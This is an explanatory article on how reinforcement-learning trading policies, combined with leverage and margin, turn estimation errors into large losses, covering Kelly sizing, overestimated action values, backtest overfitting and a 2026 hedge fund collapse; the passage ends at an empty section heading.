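# Reinforcement learning for leveraged portfolios: how model errors become large losses and what stress tests catch

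## How a learned trading policy works, and what borrowing adds

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its parameters to increase its total future reward. Portfolio management means dividing money among assets such as shares, bonds or cryptocurrencies, and revising the division as prices move. Each decision changes what the investor holds when making the next one, and reinforcement learning was designed for this kind of problem. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps the program's market observations to the positions it takes.

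An investor may also let the policy trade with borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. The lender can close the positions if losses grow large enough, so an error that would cause only a modest loss in an account without debt can wipe out one with debt.

Learned trading policies predate deep learning. In the late 1990s Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, trained a system to bet each month for or against the S&P 500 index of US shares, and it beat holding the index in a simulation of 1970 to 1994. Jiang, Xu and Liang (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem*, trained deep neural networks to manage a portfolio of twelve crypto assets, reallocating it every half hour, and reported at least a fourfold simulated gain in 50 days.

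### The training loop

Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026) describe a simple trading loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, a J.P. Morgan study first presented in 2023. The policy starts with $100,000 and divides it once a day among cash and S&P 500 sector indices.

The policy's input, called the state, here consists of the last 60 days of returns on each index, the portfolio's current weights, and three indicators of recent market volatility (the standard deviation of returns). *Reinforcement Learning in Portfolio Management*, a 2025 survey by Hu, Huang and colleagues, lists other inputs that researchers add, such as trading volume, technical indicators and news sentiment scores. Nearly everyone includes the current holdings, because the cost of reaching a new portfolio depends on the old one.

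The action is a list of target weights, each the share of the account to put in one asset. Sood and colleagues keep every weight between 0 and 1 and make the weights sum to 1. They rule out weights above 1, noting that these would mean a leveraged position.

Designers differ most in how they define the reward. The simplest choice is the change in account value, so growth from $100,000 to $101,000 gives a reward of 1,000. Jiang and colleagues used log growth, the natural logarithm of the new value divided by the old, which is about 0.00995 for the same gain. Log rewards add up over time to the log growth for the whole period, and they penalize large losses heavily. Halving the account gives a reward of about −0.69, which exactly cancels the reward for doubling it, and losing everything gives a reward of minus infinity.

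A third choice is a risk-adjusted return, usually some form of the Sharpe ratio: the average return above the interest rate, divided by volatility. An account that returns 8% a year with interest at 3% and volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The ratio describes a stretch of time and a daily reward needs a daily number, so Moody and his co-workers derived a "differential" version, which Sood and colleagues adopt. Let A be a running average of returns, B a running average of squared returns, and R today's return. The reward is

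D = (B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

with yesterday's A and B on the right-hand side. The first term grows when today's return beats the average. The second, as long as the average is positive, subtracts something for a large move in either direction.

The last component is the simulator, which replays recorded prices. It takes the portfolio weights, buys and sells whole shares at the latest price, steps forward a day, revalues the account, and returns a reward and a new state. The policy is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in current work. During training, the policy adds some randomness to its portfolio weights, and a second network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each state. PPO makes an action more likely if it does better than the prediction and less likely if it does worse. It also removes the incentive to move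 the policy beyond a set limit in one update.

Sood and colleagues train their policy for 7.5 million steps on five years of data. That is only about 1,260 trading days, so the policy trains on each day about 6,000 times. They also discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per day, so a reward one month away has about a tenth of the weight of an immediate one, and a loss that builds over half a year has little effect on the objective.

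A backtest is a simulated run of a policy on past prices. A backtest on the prices the policy trained on is weak evidence of how well the policy works, so researchers also run an out-of-sample test, which uses data that nobody used to train the policy or to choose between policies. Sood and colleagues train five agents, which differ only in their random starting point, on data from 2006 to 2010. They use 2011 to choose among the agents and 2012 to test the chosen one. They then move each period forward a year and repeat the process until they have ten test years. Over those years the policy averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.17 and a return of 12.1% a year.

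The simulator charged nothing for trading, though, and recorded prices cannot react to the policy's orders. In their critical review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a policy trained on replayed prices can learn shortcuts, such as trading at a price that nobody could have obtained at that moment. Replayed prices may be realistic enough for small orders in busy markets, but they become less so as positions grow, and leverage makes positions larger.

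### Forecast first, or learn the trade directly

In the older approach, an analyst or a model forecasts each asset's return and estimates how the assets move together, and an optimiser then uses these estimates to choose the portfolio weights. Mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, seeks the weights that give the least variance for a given expected return, or the most expected return per unit of risk.

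Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay (2024), in *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance*, list problems that arise when forecasting and trading are separate steps. The forecasting model minimises forecast error, which is not the investor's objective, and trading costs enter late, as a fixed assumption. Reinforcement learning trains on the investor's objective from the start and can account for costs when choosing a trade. Pippas and colleagues add that in practice many researchers lose this advantage by assuming a flat fee and that every order is filled.

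Sood and colleagues compared the two approaches and found a Sharpe ratio of 1.17 for the learned policy and 0.68 for mean-variance optimisation. But the optimiser's expected returns were plain averages over the previous 60 days. For an index with volatility of 16% a year, an annualised 60-day average has a standard error of about 33 percentage points (16 divided by the square root of 60/252). Such estimates are mostly noise, so the policy beat a weak form of mean-variance optimisation. Zhu and Cai would also want the baselines to include equal weights and a policy of no trading.

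A drawback of a reinforcement learning policy is that its return assumptions are hard to inspect. With an explicit forecast, a risk manager can see that a model expects a utilities index to return 30% a year and object. The policy outputs only portfolio weights. Anything it has learned about expected returns is somewhere in the network's parameters, so the first visible sign of an error may be the position itself.

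### Why market data teach so little

The signal a trading policy learns can be too weak to cover the cost of trading on it. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained 100 policies in the same way, using PPO on 103 Taiwanese shares, and tested them from January 2025 to July 2026. Putting equal money into every share and holding them returned 240%. The median policy returned 190%, and 29 of the 100 beat the passive portfolio. Random portfolios that traded as often had a median return of 189%. The shares the policies picked beat the rest by 1.50 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), but the trading needed to hold them cost 2.81.

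A simple rule, holding the 15 shares with the highest return over the past 60 days, made 308% after the same costs, and the network already had an input close to that signal. The researchers chose the rule knowing that it had worked in this period, so it may not be profitable in others. But the result does show that training can miss a pattern that the inputs contain.

Independent observations are also scarce. Lin and colleagues measured how well each policy's ranking of shares matched the day's returns. The average correlation was 0.0043, and chance alone moves one day's figure by about 0.10. If the days are independent, it takes roughly 2,200 trading days, almost nine years, for an average that small to be two standard errors above zero. Replaying five years of data 6,000 times gives the policy more chances to memorise those years but adds no evidence about the market.

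Researchers can't simply add older data, because markets pass through regimes, periods when returns, volatility and correlations behave in roughly one way. Moody and Saffell found that the input driving their system's decisions changed from the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates) in the 1970s to trends in long-term rates in the 1980s and trends in short-term rates by the early 1990s. A policy trained on old data may therefore learn relationships that no longer hold, but recent data are scarce. Most researchers compromise by training on a moving window of data and retraining every year or so.

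Returns also have fat tails, meaning that extreme days occur far more often than they would under a normal distribution. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, compared with a typical daily move of around 1%. A policy trained on data without such a day has no experience of one, and if the data include only one, the policy may memorize its details.

Correlations also rise in a crisis. *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (2026) lists synchronised sell-offs among the conditions that a real-world portfolio policy must withstand. Suppose a portfolio holds equal amounts of ten assets, each with a volatility of 20%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the portfolio's volatility is 10.6%. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the portfolio's volatility rises to 18.1%, even though no single asset has become riskier. An investor who decided how much to borrow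 based on the first figure now carries about 70% more risk than planned.

### Leverage, margin and liquidation

Leverage is the total size of all positions, long and short, divided by the investor's equity, which is their own money. Someone with $10,000 who borrows another $10,000 and buys $20,000 of shares has a leverage of 2. A long position gains when the price rises. To take a short position, the investor borrows an asset and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less.

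Short positions make it easy to misjudge leverage from a list of weights. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Filos, 2018) gives the example of a portfolio with weights of −0.5 and 1.5. They sum to 1, as weights should, but the absolute sizes of the positions add up to twice the equity. Weights of −5 and 6 also sum to 1, with a leverage of 11. A simulator that checks only the sum would accept both portfolios.

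Lenders protect themselves with margin, the equity they require as a share of position size. Initial margin is the share required to open a position, and maintenance margin is the minimum required afterwards, below which the lender or exchange acts. For ordinary US shares, initial margin is 50% under the Federal Reserve's Regulation T, and maintenance margin is 25% under the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Both figures are from CertFuel's *Margin Requirements*, a study guide for securities exams. Crypto exchanges require far less. Bybit's *Liquidation Price (Inverse Contract)* (2024) gives a minimum maintenance margin of 0.5% for Bitcoin perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire.

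When equity falls below the maintenance margin, liquidation follows: the lender or exchange closes the position by force. How far must the price fall? Let E be the equity at the start, L the leverage and m the maintenance margin. The position is worth LE and the debt is (L − 1)E. After a fall of d, the position is worth LE(1 − d) and the debt has not changed, so the equity is

LE(1 − d) − (L − 1)E = E(1 − Ld)

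Liquidation comes when this equals m times the current value of the position:

1 − Ld = mL(1 − d)

Solving for d gives

d = (1 − mL) / (L(1 − m))

For the shares, L = 2 and m = 25%, so d = 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. A fall of that size reduces $20,000 of shares to $13,333. The debt is still $10,000, so the investor has $3,333 left, which is a quarter of the position, and has lost two thirds of the original $10,000.

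For the Bitcoin contract, take L = 5 and m = 0.5%, which gives d = 0.975 / 4.975, or 19.6%. After a fall of that size, a $50,000 position bought with $10,000 of equity is worth about $40,200, with $40,000 owed. The trader has lost 98% of the equity, leaving about $200, before the exchange steps in, and if the price jumps past that point there may be nothing left. The S&P 500's one-day fall in 1987 was large enough to reach that point.

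The exact liquidation threshold depends on the venue. Binance computes maintenance margin on the current price, as the formula above does. Bybit's *Liquidation Price USDT Contract* uses the entry price instead, which changes the second answer to 19.5%. A higher maintenance margin has a larger effect. Robinhood's *Perpetual futures margin tiers by contract* includes a tier with leverage of 5 and a maintenance margin of 10%, where a fall of 11.1% triggers liquidation. A short position is liquidated when the price rises by (1 − mL) / (L(1 + m)).

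The timing also differs. An American broker's customer who falls short of the margin requirement can deposit cash or sell some of the shares, and according to CertFuel has at most 15 business days to fix the shortfall. A crypto exchange starts liquidation when its reference price touches the threshold, at any hour.

Leverage also changes as the price moves, even if the policy doesn't trade. After a 10% fall, the account that began at 5 holds $45,000 of Bitcoin on $5,000 of equity, a leverage of 9. To return to 5, the policy would have to sell $20,000 of Bitcoin into a falling market. If it does nothing and the price falls 20% in total, the account loses all its equity and can't benefit when the price recovers, while an unleveraged holder breaks even after a full recovery.

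Zhu and Cai warn that a backtest built on last-traded prices alone may report a path that the account could never have survived. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, notes that many trading simulators omit financing costs and forced liquidation or model them poorly. A policy may therefore look profitable only because its simulator is too permissive. Saidd's own currency simulator includes both, but the paper's headline gain of 57% was measured on the training data, so it is not evidence of how the policy would perform on new prices.

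### Measuring the danger

Drawdown is the fall in account value from its highest point so far. An account that rises from $100,000 to $120,000 and then falls to $90,000 is in a drawdown of 25%. The maximum drawdown is the largest such fall over a period. Sood and colleagues' policy had a maximum drawdown of 33.0%, almost the same as mean-variance optimisation, despite a far better Sharpe ratio. An investor who bought the policy's portfolio at its peak with a leverage of 2 would have come within half a percentage point of a forced sale.

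Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that an account should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Suppose that an account's six worst daily losses in 100 days were 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5%, 4% and 12%. Losses exceeded 2% on five of the 100 days, so the one-day VaR at the 95% level is 2%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the cases beyond the VaR. Here it is the average of the five worst losses, 5%. If the worst loss had been 40%, the VaR would still be 2%, but the CVaR would be 10.6%. CVaR is the more important measure for a leveraged account, because a single bad day can bring the account to its liquidation price.

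Both are estimates, and Zhu and Cai note that they depend on the part of the distribution with the least data. With five years of daily returns, a 99% VaR depends on about the dozen worst days. If those years were calm, the estimated loss will be low.

The Sharpe ratio has a different weakness in that it does not penalise leverage. Suppose the account with a return of 8%, interest at 3% and volatility of 10% borrows at the same 3% up to a leverage of 5. Its return becomes 28% and its volatility 50%, but its Sharpe ratio is still 0.5. So in a simulator without liquidation or extra borrowing costs, a Sharpe-type reward does not teach a policy to prefer a leverage of 1 to a leverage of 5. A reward based on raw profit is worse, because its expected value rises with leverage whenever the expected return exceeds the cost of the loan. A reward based on log growth does penalise leverage beyond a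 certain point, but that point depends on the expected return, which is hard to estimate from five years of prices.

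## How an error in an expected return becomes an oversized position

With a reward based on log growth, borrowing beyond a certain leverage makes the account grow more slowly. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, found the principle behind this in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who gets tips over a noisy wire and bets on them at even odds. Staking everything on every tip gives the highest average winnings, but the first wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly showed that if the tips are right with probability p, the gambler's money grows fastest over a long run of bets when each stake is a share 2p − 1 of it. Someone whose tips are right 55% of the time should therefore stake 10% on each.

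In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006), the mathematician Edward Thorp applied Kelly's rule to borrowing against shares. He had used the rule in blackjack and later in a hedge fund.

### The best leverage

Let μ be an asset's average yearly return above the interest rate, σ its yearly volatility and L the leverage. Over a short interval the asset returns some small amount r above interest, and the account gains Lr. The logarithm of the account value rises by ln(1 + Lr), which is close to Lr − L²r²/2. Over a year of such intervals, the returns add up to μ on average and the squared returns to about σ². The yearly growth rate above interest is therefore

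g(L) = Lμ − L²σ²/2

The second term is the growth lost to volatility. An account that loses 20% and then gains 20% ends at 96% of its starting value. With a leverage of 2, the swings are 40% and the account ends at 84%, so doubling the leverage quadruples the loss from 4% to 16%.

The slope of g is μ − Lσ², which reaches zero at L = μ/σ². This is the best leverage, or Kelly leverage, and the growth rate there is μ²/(2σ²). At twice this leverage, the two terms of g are equal, so the account doesn't grow.

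For an index with a true μ of 4% and a σ of 16%, the best leverage is 0.04/0.0256, or 1.56, which gives a growth rate of 3.1% a year. The table shows what $100 becomes at several leverages, measured against cash that earns interest.

| Leverage | Volatility of the account | Growth a year | Typical (median) value after ten years | Average value after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.7% | $131 | $149 |
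| 1.56 | 25% | 3.1% | $137 | $187 |
| 3.13 | 50% | 0% | $100 | $349 |
| 3.52 | 56% | −1.8% | $84 | $408 |
| 5 | 80% | −12% | $30 | $739 |

The average account keeps growing with leverage because a few very lucky accounts become enormous, but the median account grows fastest at a leverage of 1.56. Borrowing nothing lowers the median account's growth by only 0.4 percentage points a year, whereas borrowing too much lowers it by an amount that increases without limit as leverage rises.

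The formula also makes high leverage look better than it is, because it assumes that the investor continuously restores the chosen leverage, borrows at the plain interest rate and never faces a sudden jump in price. A lender would very probably liquidate a real account with a leverage of 5 before the ten years were up.

### What ten years of data can tell an investor

The investor has to estimate μ. The standard error of an average yearly return is σ/√T, where T is the number of years, so for ten years of the index it is 16%/√10, or about 5 percentage points. More frequent data don't reduce this error, as Robert Merton showed in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (1980), because the average growth of a price over ten years depends only on the first and last prices.

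An estimate of 9% is therefore ordinary. It is one standard error above the true value, and about one ten-year record in six gives an estimate at least that high. An investor who believes it calculates a best leverage of 0.09/0.0256, or 3.5, and expects growth of 15.8% a year. The account actually shrinks by 1.8% a year, even though the index had a positive expected return and the investor was right to buy it.

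The growth rate is negative when the estimate is above 8%, because the leverage is then more than twice the best level, and when the estimate is below zero, because the investor then sells short an index that tends to rise. Each of these two cases occurs in about 21% of ten-year records, so an investor who follows Kelly's formula with estimated returns does worse than cash about 43% of the time.

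The average result is also negative. Growth falls with the square of the distance from the best leverage, so the average loss from estimation error depends on the variance of the estimate. It works out to 1/(2T) a year, where T is the number of years of data. With ten years of data the loss is 5 points, which turns the 3.1% available into an average of −1.9%. The investor needs 16 years of data to match cash on average, and about 64 years to reach a t-statistic of 2 (an estimate twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously).

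The loss from estimation error grows with the number of assets. Kan and Zhou derived the general case in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (2007). For an investor who seeks the fastest growth and knows every volatility and correlation exactly, estimating the expected returns of N assets from T years of data lowers expected growth by N/(2T) a year. With ten assets and ten years of data, that is 50 percentage points a year. Adding assets allows a better mix, which raises the achievable growth, but seldom by nearly that much.

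### When the volatility changes

Volatility is much easier to estimate than expected return, because every day's return carries information about it. One year of daily returns gives the 16% figure to within about 0.7 percentage points. That estimate can still be wrong for this year if volatility has changed.

Suppose the investor knows the true μ and holds the best leverage of 1.56, and volatility then doubles to 32%. The amount volatility subtracts from growth quadruples, and the growth rate drops from 3.1% to −6.3% a year. The best leverage is now 0.39, and an investor who has not traded has four times that much.

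In the ten-asset portfolio described earlier, the rise in correlation alone cuts the best leverage to about a third of its old value, even without a doubling of volatility. An account that started at the old best leverage is then well beyond the point where growth turns negative.

### The same mistake without a forecast

A trained policy doesn't output a return forecast, but it can still take the position that a 9% forecast would justify, or a larger one.

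A policy that chooses only the leverage L, with profit as its reward, earns L times the index's return above interest each day. During training it tries positions slightly above and slightly below its usual one. The algorithm makes the larger position more likely after days when the index rises, because that position earned more, and the smaller one more likely after days when the index falls. The size of these pushes doesn't depend on the current position, so their net effect depends only on the average return in the training data. If that average is 9%, the net push is upward at a leverage of 1, 3 or 30, and training keeps increasing the position until it reaches the largest one the simulator allows.

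An average of 0.1% would also lead the policy to the largest long position, only more slowly, and a slightly negative average would lead it to the largest short position. So any nonzero estimated edge produces the maximum bet. With a limit of 5 in either direction, the policy ends up long in about 79% of ten-year records of the index, and its growth from then on is −12% a year. In the other 21% it ends up short, and its growth is −52% a year.

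More data won't fix this, because even a policy that learned the exact expected return of 4% would take the maximum leverage allowed. A linear reward trains it to maximize the average account value, shown in the last column of the table, which rises with every increase in leverage. Trading costs, randomness in the policy and stopping training early can keep a real agent below the limit, but agents trained to trade crypto futures at five times leverage appear to have settled on extreme positions.

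A log-growth reward changes the push toward more leverage from μ to μ − Lσ², which weakens as the position grows and reverses once the position is too large, so training settles at a finite leverage. But μ is still the average return in the training data. After a decade in which the index returned 9%, a policy trained on log growth chooses a leverage of 3.5 and then loses 1.8% a year, like the investor with the explicit forecast.

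The error can grow when a policy takes indicators of volatility and trend as inputs, because it may learn a different position for each market condition. If it in effect sorts ten years of data into ten equally common conditions, it has one year of data on each, and the standard error of each average return is 16 percentage points. Under the growth formula, an error of 16 points in expected return becomes an error of 6 in leverage. A flexible network may fit an apparent edge in almost every condition.

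A risk manager can use the same relationship in reverse to find the forecast that a position implies. If L = μ/σ² is the best leverage for a forecast of μ, then a position with leverage L implies a forecast of Lσ². If a policy holds the index at a leverage of 5, its position implies a forecast that the index will beat the interest rate by 12.8% a year, and the risk manager can decide whether to believe that.

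### Overestimated action values

A second error arises in methods that learn a value for each possible action, the best known of which is Q-learning. For each state and action, the program stores an estimate of the total reward that should follow. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz found the flaw in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly zero and each estimate contains some random error. The largest of the ten estimates will almost certainly be above zero, because the maximum picks out whichever action had the luckiest error. If there are m equally good actions, errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, and a discount factor γ, each update overshoots by

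γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With 11 actions, errors of up to 1 point and a discount factor of 0.9, the overestimate from a single step is 0.75 points. This then inflates the estimates for earlier states. If every state has the same problem, the total overestimate settles at ten times the single-step figure, or 7.5 points.

Hado van Hasselt demonstrated the effect with roulette in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The program could place any of 170 different one-dollar bets or walk away, and nearly every bet loses about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with a standard learning rate still valued every bet at more than $20. Van Hasselt's remedy was to train two sets of estimates on separate experience, using one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to supply its value. An action that looks best in the first set by luck is not systematically overvalued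 in the second, and in the roulette test the large overestimate disappeared.

Leverage multiplies the errors in the estimated profits that the program compares when it chooses a position. If the estimate of the index's return is off by 5 percentage points, the estimated profit from a leverage of 5 is off by 25. Suppose the true excess return is zero, so that no position earns anything on average, and the program has ten years of data. The largest position allowed will look best, long if the error is positive and short if it is negative. On average, the program will estimate that position's excess return at about 4% a year if the leverage limit is 1 and about 20% if the limit is 5.

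Double Q-learning helps less here than in roulette. A roulette simulator can generate independent spins for each set of estimates, but a market simulator replays one price history. If both sets learn from the same ten years, both contain the same 5-point error, and neither can correct the other. Splitting the history in two makes the errors independent but leaves each set only five years of data. Even an unbiased estimate doesn't shrink the position, because when the reward is linear, the program takes the largest position allowed whenever its estimate isn't zero.

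PPO, the algorithm in the J.P. Morgan study, does not maximize over action values, so it avoids this bias. But replaying the same days in training favours the same lucky actions each time.

### Betting a fraction of Kelly

The standard defence is to hold only part of the leverage that the formula recommends. Half of it, "half Kelly", is a common choice.

The growth curve is flat near its top, so halving the Kelly leverage reduces growth only modestly. With the true figures for the index, half Kelly means a leverage of 0.78. Compared with full Kelly, growth falls from 3.1% to 2.3% a year, but the account's volatility halves, from 25% to 12.5%. In the same model, the chance that the account ever falls to half its starting value, relative to cash, drops from 50% to 12.5%.

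Half Kelly helps more when the estimate is wrong. The investor who believed in 9% would hold 1.76 times their wealth instead of 3.5, and would grow at 3.1% a year instead of losing 1.8%. Across all possible ten-year records, average growth is 1.1% with half Kelly and −1.9% with full Kelly.

Baker and McHale showed in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013) that a bettor who uses estimated probabilities should shrink the Kelly stake, and confirmed the improvement in simulations and on tennis betting data. For the index, the best fraction with ten years of data is 0.38, which gives average growth of 1.2%. But calculating this fraction requires the true ratio of return to volatility, which the investor was trying to estimate. Half Kelly is a rule of thumb that does reasonably well over a wide range of true values of that ratio.

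If volatility doubles, half Kelly gives zero growth. If the true edge is zero, every leveraged position loses ground to cash over time, and a smaller one only loses more slowly. Taking a fraction also doesn't help with a linear reward, because half of the maximum position is still arbitrary. A designer can instead build the fraction into the reward by doubling the variance penalty in the growth formula, which halves the leverage that training converges to. A hard limit, such as a cap on value at risk, bounds the position whatever the policy has learned.

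### Situational Awareness

The collapse of the hedge fund Situational Awareness in July 2026 is a large example of leverage overwhelming a confident view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the fund in 2024 to bet on companies that supply the AI industry. People chose its positions, so its collapse is evidence about leverage, not reinforcement learning.

On 24 July the fund told its investors that it had returned 439% after fees in the first half of the year. Aschenbrenner also invited them to put in new money by 1 August, according to The Decoder, which cited the Financial Times. AI stocks were already falling. The fund faced a "barrage of margin calls" and began selling (Fortune, 2026). On 30 July the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's publicly traded shares at more than 10% below their market value (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting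 married in Carmel*). In a letter to investors quoted by Sen and Saini for Reuters, Aschenbrenner said that the fund had struggled to stay within its risk limits as "market liquidity dried up". By then it had removed all its leverage.

The fund lost 67% in July. Roytburg, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, says it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, a leverage of four to five. At a leverage of four, a 25% fall in prices wipes out all the equity, and some of the memory-chip stocks the fund favoured fell by 30%. It survived with about $10 billion, including a private stake in the AI company Anthropic. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, points out that no lender would have accepted that stake as collateral, so no lender could force its sale.

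Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, argues that the 439% return was itself a sign of too much leverage. He assumes, very generously, that a concentrated AI portfolio beats cash by 40% a year with a volatility of 50%. The best leverage is then 1.6, and the expected growth over half a year is 17%. At that leverage, a half-year return of 439% would occur less than once in a century. The growth formula gives the same answers. At the reported leverage of 4, it gives a growth rate of −40% a year on Brown's assumptions. For 439% to be the normal half-year result at the best leverage, the portfolio would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6, compared with 0.8 in Brown's case.

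Betting exactly twice the optimum gives zero growth, so Brown overstates the risk in writing that it guarantees losing everything. The practical difference is small, because an account with no growth and very high volatility will eventually fall to any given level, including the one at which its lenders step in.

We can't tell from the fund's record whether it really had such an edge. At 50% volatility, an estimate of the average yearly return from half a year of data has a standard error of about 71 percentage points, before any leverage. A skilled manager could have produced the returns for the half-year to June, but so could a lucky one with too much debt. Cliff Asness, AQR's co-founder, summed up the lesson for The Free Press as "You never go full Kelly". If Brown's assumptions are anywhere near right, the fund's positions were well above the full Kelly size.

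The fund also had short positions that should have limited its losses in a downturn, but according to an analysis from the Columbia School of Professional Studies, they added to the losses. The fund had bought AI infrastructure companies and bet against software companies, and both sides of the portfolio depended on optimism about AI. When sentiment reversed, both lost money at the same time. The σ in the growth formula was therefore much larger than the mix of long and short positions suggested.

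*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports a loss of 65% in the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September. Together, these figures imply that money invested in January had grown to about 5.39 times its original value by the end of June, since 5.39 times 0.35 is about 1.89. An investor who joined at the start of July had lost 65% by the end of September, even though January investors were still ahead.

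Since then the fund has stopped borrowing and is looking for a chief risk officer, but it still invests in volatile stocks. By the end of September it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian cloud computing company, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, though it isn't clear whether the fund still owned them. An investor who held the shares through that fall without borrowing would have kept 42% of the money, while one with leverage of 1.75 would have lost all of it.

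## Choosing the best of many trained agents

Estimation error can mislead an investor who looks at a single strategy, but developers of learned policies usually compare many. They train agents with different settings and random starting points, backtest them all and keep the one with the best record. That record reflects both skill and luck, so it overstates what the agent will earn later, even if every backtest ran without a mistake. Researchers call this backtest overfitting.

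Suppose a developer trains 100 agents with no skill, so that each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and backtests them on five years of data. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from y years of data has a standard error of about 1/√y, or 0.45 here. The largest of 100 independent normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best agent will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) gives the same scaling, in which the best Sharpe ratio produced by luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years.

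The Kelly leverage, which is the Sharpe ratio divided by the volatility, is 7 for this agent. At that leverage, the developer expects the account to grow by about 90% a year relative to cash. Since the agent has no edge, the median account loses about 47% a year. Half Kelly reduces the loss to 15%.

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014; reprinted for a statistics class in Donoho, 2020, *STATS 207 L18*) sets a limit of 45 independent configurations for a backtest on five years of data. With more than that, the best of a set of worthless strategies has an expected backtest Sharpe ratio above 1. Reinforcement learning projects easily exceed 45, because each combination of learning rate, network size and reward counts as another configuration.

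### Rejecting agents before the 2022 crypto crash

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022), Gort, Liu and colleagues tried to detect overfitted agents before they traded. Their agents held cash and ten crypto assets, including Bitcoin, Ether and Solana, and could trade every five minutes at a cost of 0.3% of each trade. They could not borrow or sell short. The reward was the change in account value.

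The training data covered only 87 days, from 2 February to 30 April 2022. The researchers cut this period into five blocks and held out two at a time for validation, which gives ten ways to split the data. They drew 50 random combinations of six training settings from 2,700 possibilities and trained an agent on every split for each combination, which took 500 training runs for one algorithm. If at least 5% of the possible combinations are good, 50 random draws have a better than 90% chance of including one.

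They did this for PPO and for two algorithms that learn action values, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). For comparison, they also tuned PPO in two more common ways. What they call the walk-forward method uses a single split into a training period and a later validation period. K-fold cross-validation uses each of five blocks once as the validation set.

To decide which agents to trust, Gort and colleagues estimated the probability of backtest overfitting, a measure from Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*. It is the probability that the configuration with the best past record will do worse than the median configuration on new data. The calculation has five steps:

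1. Put the returns of the 50 configurations side by side in a table, with one column per configuration and one row per time step.
2. Cut the rows into 14 blocks. Call seven of them in-sample and the other seven out-of-sample. There are 3,432 ways to do this.
3. For each way, find the column with the best in-sample performance and look up its rank r among the 50 columns out-of-sample, where 50 is the best.
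4. Compute the relative rank ω = r/51 and its logit, ln(ω/(1 − ω)). A winner that comes 40th has a logit of 1.29, and one that comes 10th has a logit of −1.41.
5. Count the share of the 3,432 cases in which the logit is negative, meaning that the in-sample winner finished in the lower half.

If the settings made no difference, the winner would rank in the lower half about 50% of the time. Gort and colleagues rejected any agent whose estimate was 10% or more. This threshold is a convention. Although they call it a significance level, it doesn't set the rate of wrong rejections, because the estimate is not a p-value.

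The test period, from 1 May to 27 June 2022, contained two crashes.

| Portfolio | Estimated probability of overfitting | Verdict | Return in the test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ten splits | 8.0% | accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO, K-fold | 7.9% | accepted | −55.5% |
| TD3, ten splits | 9.6% | accepted | −59.1% |
| PPO, single split | 17.5% | rejected | −49.4% |
| SAC, ten splits | 21.3% | rejected | −59.5% |
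| Equal weights in the ten coins | – | – | −47.8% |
| S&P index of crypto assets | – | – | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earn more than overfitted ones, equal weights and the index, but only one of the three accepted agents in their table did. The other two lost more than either equal weights or the rejected PPO agent, and the agent with the lowest overfitting estimate lost 56%. Five agents and a single two-month test provide little evidence for or against the rejection rule.

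The best agent's result also depended on information from the test period. The simulator had a safety rule that sold all holdings when an index of crypto volatility passed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 90.1, the index's average during the two crashes in the test period. A trader on 1 May could not have known that number. The equal-weight portfolio had no such rule.

The estimate compares configurations only with each other, so it will be low even if all 50 lose money in a crash, as long as they keep roughly the same order. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) objects that the out-of-sample sets overlap heavily and are therefore highly correlated. Recombining 14 blocks of data does not produce 3,432 independent tests. Gort and colleagues also averaged each configuration's returns over the ten splits before building the table, which mixes different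 dates in one row, whereas the original method keeps one date per row.

The accepted TD3 agent lost 59% without debt. At a leverage of 2, the same positions would have lost the whole account. Estimating the probability of overfitting may help a developer choose between configurations, but it is no basis for deciding how much to borrow.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

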